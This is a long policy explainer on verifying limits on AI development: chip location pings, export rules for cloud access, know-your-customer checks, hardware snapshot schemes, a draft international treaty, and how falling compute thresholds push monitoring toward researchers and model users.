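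A smuggled chip will usually send no reply to a ping rather than a false one. A missing reply is ambiguous, because chips in crates, warehouses and repair shops don't reply either. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, points out that pings reveal little during shipping and storage. Smugglers typically divert chips in transit, so investigators may learn of a diversion only weeks later, when a chip fails to check in from its new location. By then, the shell company involved may be gone.

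### Pings against inspectors

In October 2026, CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, in which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compare five families of methods: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory-management software and geolocation. Geolocation includes pings, GPS and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

A method had to meet four criteria. It had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met them all. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. (Video shows the problem well: Avellar warns that an operator could stage the scene or use AI to generate the footage.)

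The team compared the two remaining methods, inspections and pings, by simulating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect in more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This is strong evidence that pings are at least as cost-effective as inspections, provided that real conditions fall within the simulated ranges. It doesn't show that pings would catch most smuggling, and Feldgoise says they have "serious limitations". He expects them to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but he calls the amount of deterrence unknowable.

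The costs look small. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than a million dollars to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new trusted servers at about 25,000 dollars each per year, or 2.5 to 12.5 million dollars a year in total. The difference may depend largely on whether the operator can rent existing cloud servers, as researchers did when they demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Even the highest figure is less than the value of the fifty shipments that C4ADS found.

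Pings produce leads that people at BIS have to follow up, and people are a scarcer resource. Avellar describes an agency with a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and doubts that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. Avellar suggests using pings as a first check and sending inspectors only when something looks wrong, perhaps with accredited private auditors doing part of the work.

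### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of location check compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and by December 2026 it was one of three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so passage looks likely, but the final text had not been published as of 4 December.

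The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would not necessarily require chips to report their location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the main clauses. Within a year of enactment (the original bill allowed 180 days), the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. The department could choose pings, but it could also accept audits or companies' own attestations, and attestations would hardly meet CSET's criteria. Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which could give a dishonest operator time to prepare.

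Another clause requires a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, so a missing response would have to be reported too. A second clause, the closest thing in the bill to a chip registry, allows but does not require the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

If smuggling continued at the estimated pace of 2024 and 2025, about 225,000 more chips could reach China before the one-year deadline. The duty also covers only chips that go abroad, so it would not apply to someone training a dangerous model in Texas on chips bought there.

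In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Hoefer adds that the burden would fall mostly on honest companies, and that a worldwide system for locating chips would itself attract hackers. Nvidia has argued against "kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), but pings require neither. A more serious worry is that foreign buyers who distrust American tracking might turn to Huawei, although its chips are still behind. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that reliable tracking would let the government approve more exports.

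Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private that chip tracking is feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in tracking being seen as feasible, but Nvidia's later conduct fits his account.

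On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia had introduced the tool in 2025 as an optional way for customers to monitor their own chips. According to Voltgrid News, Reuters presented the move as an attempt to keep high-end chips from being diverted. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be. Operators can then show the results to BIS in an audit.

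Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, under a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved in two years. It has not given a start date, listed the covered models or said what happens to operators who refuse. The signed replies work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so this method could miss many older chips.

Foster plans to go further with a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. This would deal with chips that never check in, since they would not be allowed to work, but it comes much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia opposes.

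Even perfect location data would not reveal who is using the chips remotely. In his opening statement at Huang's hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could answer every ping correctly from the building listed in the registry while a developer in China trains a model on them. Catching that requires knowing who has rented the chips and what the chips are computing.

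## Can they tell what the chips are being used for?

A company that rents out chips has to bill its customers, so it already records much of what a regulator would want to know. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, studied cloud providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find out what they can observe and how easily a customer could falsify it:

| What the provider sees | Examples | Can the customer disguise it? |
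|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, payment card, IP address | Often |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Hardly at all |
| Data on the cluster | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes, but probably at the price of slower work |
| Data on each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Yes, at a similar price |
| Code, training data, model | (normally nothing) | No need to |

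Billing data is enough for what Heim and colleagues call **compute accounting**. If the provider assumes that the chips ran at top speed for the whole rental period, it can calculate the maximum FLOP the customer could have used. Measurements of how busy the chips were make the estimate more accurate.

**Workload classification** means working out what kind of job is running. A very large training run stands out because it keeps tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Classifiers trained on a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy.

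That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware, and had no reason to hide anything. Even if the figure held up in practice, a provider with 2,000 large jobs a year would misclassify about 100 of them, and Heim and colleagues warn that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator.

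Neither technique shows what a model is for. Training a model to find new drugs can take the same chips for the same number of days as training one to break into power stations, with only the code and data differing.

### One large order

Customer checks are supposed to supply some of the missing context. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted them from banking. Suppose a start-up asks an American provider for 40,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and that the scheme applies from 10^26 FLOP. (That was the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.) The order would go through roughly these steps:

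1. *Size.* At 40 per cent of capacity, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the scheme applies.
2. *Identity.* The start-up hands over its proof of incorporation, its registered address and a list of its directors. It also names everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it, with their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses.
3. *Verification.* The provider compares all this with government registers, sanctions lists and export-control lists.
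4. *Purpose.* The start-up explains in outline what it wants the chips for and whether it will sublet any.
5. *Risk.* The provider looks for warning signs, such as money of unclear origin, directors with ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. If the customer fits a profile that the government has defined as high-risk, the provider reports it.
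6. *Monitoring.* If the start-up said it would run a chatbot and the chips behave as if they were training a model, the provider reopens the file.

The start-up would cross the threshold on day 73. A provider that relied only on billing data, and so assumed the chips were always running at full capacity, would calculate that it crossed on day 29. Egan and Heim want the checks finished before a customer reaches the threshold, even if the customer began with a small order and kept adding to it.

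The obvious way around the scheme is to split the order. Four shell companies could each rent 10,000 chips from a different provider, and each would use about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. They could take turns training the same model, passing the weights from one to the next. The providers would notice only if they shared information and recognised that the companies had a common owner. Egan and Heim recommend such sharing and ask the government for guidance on how it fits with antitrust law. Heim and colleagues add that providers should record the *rate* of computation as well as the total, because a customer who could reach the threshold within months deserves attention even if no single account ever reaches it.

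Another problem is that many of the largest AI developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would sensibly apply the rules to internal use as well, but a company reporting on its own use is hardly an independent check.

### What became of the American proposals

In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. An executive order by President Biden also called for providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department apparently never finalized the proposal.

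Export controls brought back customer checks in November 2026. Until then, the controls had a large gap for rented chips. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud.

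The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from those countries.

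The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January, so details may still change.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in export law. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, counted across all the data centres that an operator has linked together. That is a small cluster for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but at 40 per cent of capacity it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. The draft treaty described below would ban training altogether at 10^24 FLOP.

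The rule depends on where the customer comes from and, like the Chip Security Act, would not cover a dangerous project inside the United States. The main exception depends on use, since commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers, need no licence under this part of the rule. Customers therefore have a motive to label a language model as a recommender system, and someone has to classify the workload to tell the two apart.

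### Snapshots of the weights

All of this assumes the provider is honest. A government checking a rival's data centres can't rely on the operator's billing records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how the chips themselves might supply the evidence, and later proposals for hardware-based checking draw on its design.

Software built into the chip interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. If the moments were predictable, the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The operator keeps the copy, and the chip stores only a hash of it, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would produce. The inspector learns nothing about the model from the hash alone, but can later use it to check whether the operator has handed over the right copy.

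The developer keeps a record of each training run: the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. When an inspector finds a fingerprint on a chip, the developer must produce the record of the run it came from. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector recomputes sampled segments, starting from one saved version and checking that the training leads to the next. Shavit thinks it plausible that nobody could invent a false history that fits the weights, because the data and settings almost exactly determine them. The scheme depends on this being true, which was still an open research problem when Shavit wrote.

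A genuine record would show much more than the amount of computation. For example, an inspector could check whether the training data included software exploits, or test how well the finished model performs at a dangerous task.

Inspectors would also examine some chips physically, because an operator with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security. Most ways of doing so damage the chip visibly. They need only a random sample, since a single incriminating chip exposes the whole run. If *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip is incriminating, then

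chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of chips inspected

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the 5,000 will have saved at least one within 30 days. The chance *q* that a randomly chosen chip has saved a snapshot of the run is therefore 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75 per cent. Inspecting 48 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, and inspecting 95 gives 99 per cent. If the 5,000 were hidden among a million chips, inspectors would need to check 484 for the same 90 per cent chance.

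Shavit applied this reasoning to the whole world. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP, assuming the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors grows in proportion to the world's computing capacity, so ten times the capacity would require about 2,300, which is still a small agency by the standards of most governments.

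However, the 90 per cent figure is for catching a run within 30 days of its end. By then the developer has the model and may have copied it anywhere. Shavit proposes setting the inspectors' threshold at a fraction of the legal one and sampling continuously, which catches the run earlier but needs more inspections.

Some other difficulties are harder to fix. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it is training a neural network. Until somebody finds one, operators would have to exempt some of their chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Several companies could also each lend a few chips to a joint run, so an international inspectorate would have to treat them all as a single operator.

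### A treaty on paper

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that would use nearly every kind of check at once. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits:

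| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

The upper limit is below what some companies had already used to train a model by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. As in Barnett's plan, older models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

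The last column explains the rule on hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would update the register every 90 days after that. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues write that finding a site with 100,000 chips is easy, but that it may become quite difficult below 100 chips, so the 16-chip threshold is partly an aspiration.

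The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other countries could join. Each of the two would have a veto on the executive council. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. Before any run in the middle band, inspectors representing both countries would have to be physically present and approve it in writing. Countries that refused to join would get no AI chips, and one that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, if those failed, other measures to disrupt the project.

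Parts of this have precedents. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless a government inspector is on site. The precedents for rivals inspecting each other are more limited. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and American inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving certain factories but could not enter the factories. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist and propose building up to it in stages.

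### Training is easier to check than use

The draft argues that it is much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing something dangerous, so it concentrates on training.

One approach is to limit the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the weights, while a finished model answering questions needs to send little more than text to the outside world. Inspectors could therefore make large training runs impractical by fitting slow cables between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. They can serve a chatbot but can't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors don't have to read any code, but better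 methods of training across distant sites would weaken the limit.

Another is that the rule for training sets a numerical limit. An operator can account for its chip-hours, and an inspector can check whether enough are missing for a forbidden run. Nothing comparable works for rules on how a model is used. An hour spent helping a student understand how a virus enters a cell could consume the same power and produce the same traffic as an hour spent helping someone alter the virus. To tell them apart, the monitor has to read the content.

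Finally, verifying how a model is used requires checking every copy of it. If the weights exist only in one well-guarded data centre, a monitor there can see everything the model does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as a promising approach. It no longer works once someone has taken a copy of the weights elsewhere.

So a ban on new training protects people only if existing models are safe enough to leave running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments have to control use as well, and by more invasive means. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially speeding up the creation of superintelligence. They probably could not say the same about the models of late 2026, and each new generation makes a treaty limited to training less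 adequate.

### What is ready

| Method | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| Customer checks and compute accounting | Possible now with data that providers already hold |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Possible now, if the operator lets inspectors in |
| Limits on connections between chips | Probably need only small changes to existing technology |
| Classifying jobs from power use and similar data | Promising with honest operators, difficult against a state that cheats |
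| Recomputing parts of declared jobs | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Tamper-proof processors added to existing chips | Perhaps two years to design and test, then installation |
| Secure monitoring built into new chips | Perhaps two to five years of development, then production |

The ratings for the rows from inspectors to added processors come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which concludes that the vast majority of the methods it surveys need years of research. Onni Aarne and colleagues made the older estimate in the last row in 2024, for chips that could withstand a capable state cheating in secret. Such estimates assume that someone is doing the work, but more than a year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and restarted the two to five years from their own date.

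Hardware could in principle enforce a limit as well as report on it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes chips with a built-in cap on FLOP, and licences that chips could check without an internet connection. The paper calls this plan a "pause button" and argues that credible mechanisms already exist, but it acknowledges that those that require hardware changes are not all ready to deploy, and the plan is still mostly at the design stage.

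Physical access can replace much of the missing technology. An inspector who can walk through the building, look at the cables and read the code does not need a tamper-proof chip to check them. But operators are unwilling to give inspectors that much access. The MIRI draft would require developers of mid-sized models to show the technical body *all* their training code and data, which may include medical records, bank details, trade secrets or classified material. The body could also ask for copies of the model.

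The draft includes safeguards against leaks. Staff would see the data only under supervision, the system would log their access, and inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building. But a better training method may be simple enough to remember, and the person who remembers it could work for the rival government. Researchers are developing techniques that would prove a fact about a training run without revealing the rest, though existing chips may not be secure enough for these techniques to work against a state.

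### Full visibility or no power

The draft also covers the years before better technology arrives. If the technical body can't get sufficient assurance about what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. That chips are off is much easier to verify than any statement about software, because an idle data centre draws little power and gives off little heat. The rule also gives operators a reason to cooperate, since switched-off chips earn nothing.

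Armies and intelligence agencies would never let a rival's inspectors read their code, and they would not readily switch off their computers. The draft therefore lets sensitive facilities rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Probably no state would sign without this concession, but a military data centre is also where a government would be most likely to hide a secret project, and the automated methods are not ready.

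If chips are only switched off, a country that expelled the inspectors could switch them back on. All its hardware would be in a few large buildings, ready to use. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories instead, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they accept that other governments might have little time to react if a country restarted its chips.

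## What does compute monitoring miss, and how far would surveillance have to spread?

A limit on training compute works only while dangerous models need large clusters of chips, which inspectors can find, and models trained below the limit are harmless. Better algorithms, training spread over many small sites and heavier use of inference can each undermine one of these conditions. A limit on training also can't prevent the misuse of a dangerous model that has already been released.

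Barnett lists 15 "pathways" by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, in four groups: failures to track hardware, erosion of the training threshold, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles such as states refusing inspections. Barnett rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms; new methods, including heavier inference; the development of dangerous models; the release of dangerous models; and the release of models that can run and copy themselves without human help. All five concern software, and police can't take back published ideas the way they can seize smuggled chips.

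### A threshold that has to keep falling

A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor *g* each year, the time until it has fallen a hundredfold is:

years = log 100 ÷ log *g*

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP of training today. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, the capability would need only 10^24 FLOP after about 1.1 to 4.2 years. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, so anyone could then build the model without breaking that limit.

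Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest cluster authorities need to watch shrinks at the same rate. If their limit of 16 H100 chips were exactly right today, a threefold yearly gain would mean lowering it to about five chips after a year and one chip after two and a half years. With a sixtyfold yearly gain, it would fall to one chip in eight months. Monitoring would then have to extend to ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

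### Threefold or sixtyfold?

The two figures measure different things. The threefold estimate, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The sixtyfold estimate, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures how quickly later developers could match an earlier model's test scores with less compute.

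Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because a later developer can train on the earlier model's outputs (distillation) and already knows that the goal is achievable. The newer scores also reflect improvements from post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training. The catch-up rate is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how soon others can copy a dangerous model.

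But the sixtyfold figure is uncertain. Scher fitted a separate trend at each of a dozen score levels, and the results ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, some based on only two or three models. Sixty is an average that uses Scher's subjective weights, and the median is 16. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that such a wide spread shows the method is unreliable, and that developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to do well on tests. But he agreed that threefold is too low an estimate for catching up. Scher forecast that the compute needed to match one particular model would fall 20-fold over the following year, and Shah forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

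Other estimates mostly lie in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviews the published figures, which run from 1.1 to 300, and gives a best guess of tenfold. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds 1.6-fold when the amount of data and model size stay fixed.

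| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 9.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training | 3× | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2.6 years |
| Ho's best guess, all training | 10× | 2 years |
| Scher's median, catching up | 16× | 1.7 years |
| Scher's weighted average, catching up | 60× | 1.1 years |

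There may not even be a single rate of algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new components. At that scale, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain the 2024 study had found. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as training runs get larger, chiefly the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their tests, an older design needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

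If these findings are right, someone with only a few chips gains much less from better algorithms than a large company does, and thresholds erode more slowly at the small scales where monitoring is hardest. This is the best reason to doubt the most alarming figures. However, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about modern models depend on extrapolating to 10^23. The experiments also left out better training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the progress. Distillation in particular helps small developers. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute.

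### Many small sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways of spreading out a training run. In distributed training, one organisation links several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many people contribute chips over the internet with nobody in charge.

Large companies already use distributed training, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site. This poses little problem for inspectors because the individual sites are still very large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, each of which would draw about as much power as a large aluminium smelter.

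Decentralised training runs are harder to find but much smaller than frontier runs. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla estimates that the largest used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in frontier runs. Their compute has grown about 20-fold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth for the largest models overall at about fivefold a year. Sevilla still doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. By a rough extrapolation, a run spread across 10,000 sites would also need six times as much compute as a run at one site.

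For a strict limit, though, these runs should be compared with the limit itself rather than with the frontier. The largest had already used more than half of a 10^24 FLOP limit, and at a growth rate of 20-fold a year, the next ones would pass it within a few months.

Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assigning intelligence agencies to find the groups involved. Searching internet traffic goes much further than counting chips, because it can affect people who own no AI chips.

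### A few chips are enough to run a model

Developers can also make a model more capable without more training by letting it work longer on each problem. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models, which do this, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests, and that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. A rule based on training FLOP alone would have treated GPT-4.5 as more dangerous, even though it is the older and weaker model.

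Barnett notes that if dangerous results require a lot of inference, they may be possible only on large clusters that authorities already monitor. Scher doubts that the cost of inference would stop many attackers, and cites a study in which AI models developed working software exploits for about $24 each.

The problem is worst once somebody has released a dangerous model's weights, because a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. Monitoring therefore works much better for training than for inference, which can run at sites too small to find reliably. If each copy of a model needed eight chips, the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 could run about 56,000 copies.

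After a model's weights are released publicly, authorities would have to find and monitor nearly every small cluster in the world, which Barnett thinks could be effectively impossible. If only a limited group had the weights, the police might be able to stop them from spreading further, though they could hardly prove they had succeeded. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a model at scale still takes large clusters, so governments would keep some control over mass use. That control does little to stop a small group planning an attack, which may need only one copy.

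### Monitoring research and researchers

If better algorithms keep lowering the threshold, a lasting limit has to slow algorithmic progress too. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

Algorithm research is much harder to detect than a large training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the hardware their inventors used. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. The inventors of the Transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable".

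The eight-chip figure probably understates the compute that research needs. Barnett counted only the experiments in the original publications, which leaves out failures and much of the later testing at larger scale. The amount of hardware used was also roughly doubling every year, and on that trend the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

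A few hidden chips may be enough to come up with an idea but not to show that it works at scale. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors check training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret group could still make discoveries, but it would struggle to use those discoveries on most of the world's chips.

That check is one of 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue of ways to verify a ban on certain AI research:

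| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, monitoring software on work devices, advance review of research plans |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, screening what people ask AI models to do |
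| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Stopping the spread of algorithms and of models that can do AI research |

Some of these measures would intrude deeply into researchers' lives. Intelligence agencies could intercept their communications, look for signs of hiring or chip rentals in financial records, and question people close to them. Researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers that inspectors oversee. Scher includes lie detectors because even a weak signal could prompt an investigation, though scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. The MIRI draft also suggests tracking where people who used to do restricted research now work.

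The number of people affected depends on whom governments count as relevant researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, while tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure. Monitoring that group would cover far fewer people than Bostrom's plan to put a camera on everyone, but it could miss an unknown academic with a new idea.

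Scher warns that bad actors could use some of these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of that risk, and Scher thinks they and intelligence gathering are probably the best ways to find secret projects. Secret data centres remain the hardest problem, since checks on chip use cover only the chips inspectors know about. The problem will get worse if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but no human experts.

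### Does monitoring chips lead to monitoring people?

How far surveillance would have to spread depends on what the government is trying to achieve. A government that only wants to know who is training the largest models can monitor only large data centres and accept that smaller developers will catch up. Barnett says that strict monitoring is less useful to governments willing to accept much less certainty. But a government that wants to keep a capability out of everyone's hands indefinitely will have a reason to expand its monitoring each time it misses something. It would move on to smaller clusters, then to researchers, and, after a model is released, to what people do with a handful of chips. This expansion isn't automatic, because the government could decide at any point that the remaining risk is tolerable.

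Barnett, Scher and their colleagues argue that acting early keeps the monitoring narrow. If governments stop training before a catastrophically dangerous model exists, people can go on using today's models without anyone reading their requests. If governments also restrict research, the threshold falls much more slowly. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would become about 12 per cent, and the threshold would take 42 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. A sixtyfold yearly gain would become about 50 per cent, and the same fall would take 11 years.

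These delays are valuable, but governments would still have to keep lowering the threshold. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. The delay also depends on restrictions that governments can enforce only by monitoring researchers. Acting early would therefore spare the general public but keep researchers under surveillance for as long as the limit lasts, which Scher and colleagues say could be decades.

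Early action may also no longer be possible. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if such systems can keep improving their own software, limits on hardware will not stop them from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Inspectors would then have to screen what AI models are working on wherever they run. Scher observes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but this screening would also cover the questions people ask the models.

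Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse their agreement, but they think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument supports stopping superintelligence but doesn't establish how much monitoring is too much. Barnett's case for acting early doesn't set a limit either. Barnett recommends caution because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, but for the same reason nobody can show that a threshold is already low enough.

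## Does monitoring people's use of AI catch those planning mass harm?

Tracking AI chips does little to prevent misuse of a model that needs only a few of them, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can read every request. The company can refuse to help someone planning mass harm, but that person can still look for help elsewhere. To catch them, somebody has to notice the conversation, understand it and tell people with the power to act.

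### From a message to the police

A suspicious conversation can go through five stages:

1. *Automated screening.* Classifiers, which are AI models that sort text, score requests and answers for signs of misuse. One common type, the guard model, reads a written policy and replies "safe" or "unsafe", and the system can then block the answer at once. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), guard models are often tied to their own list of harms, so a new kind of misuse may fit no category.
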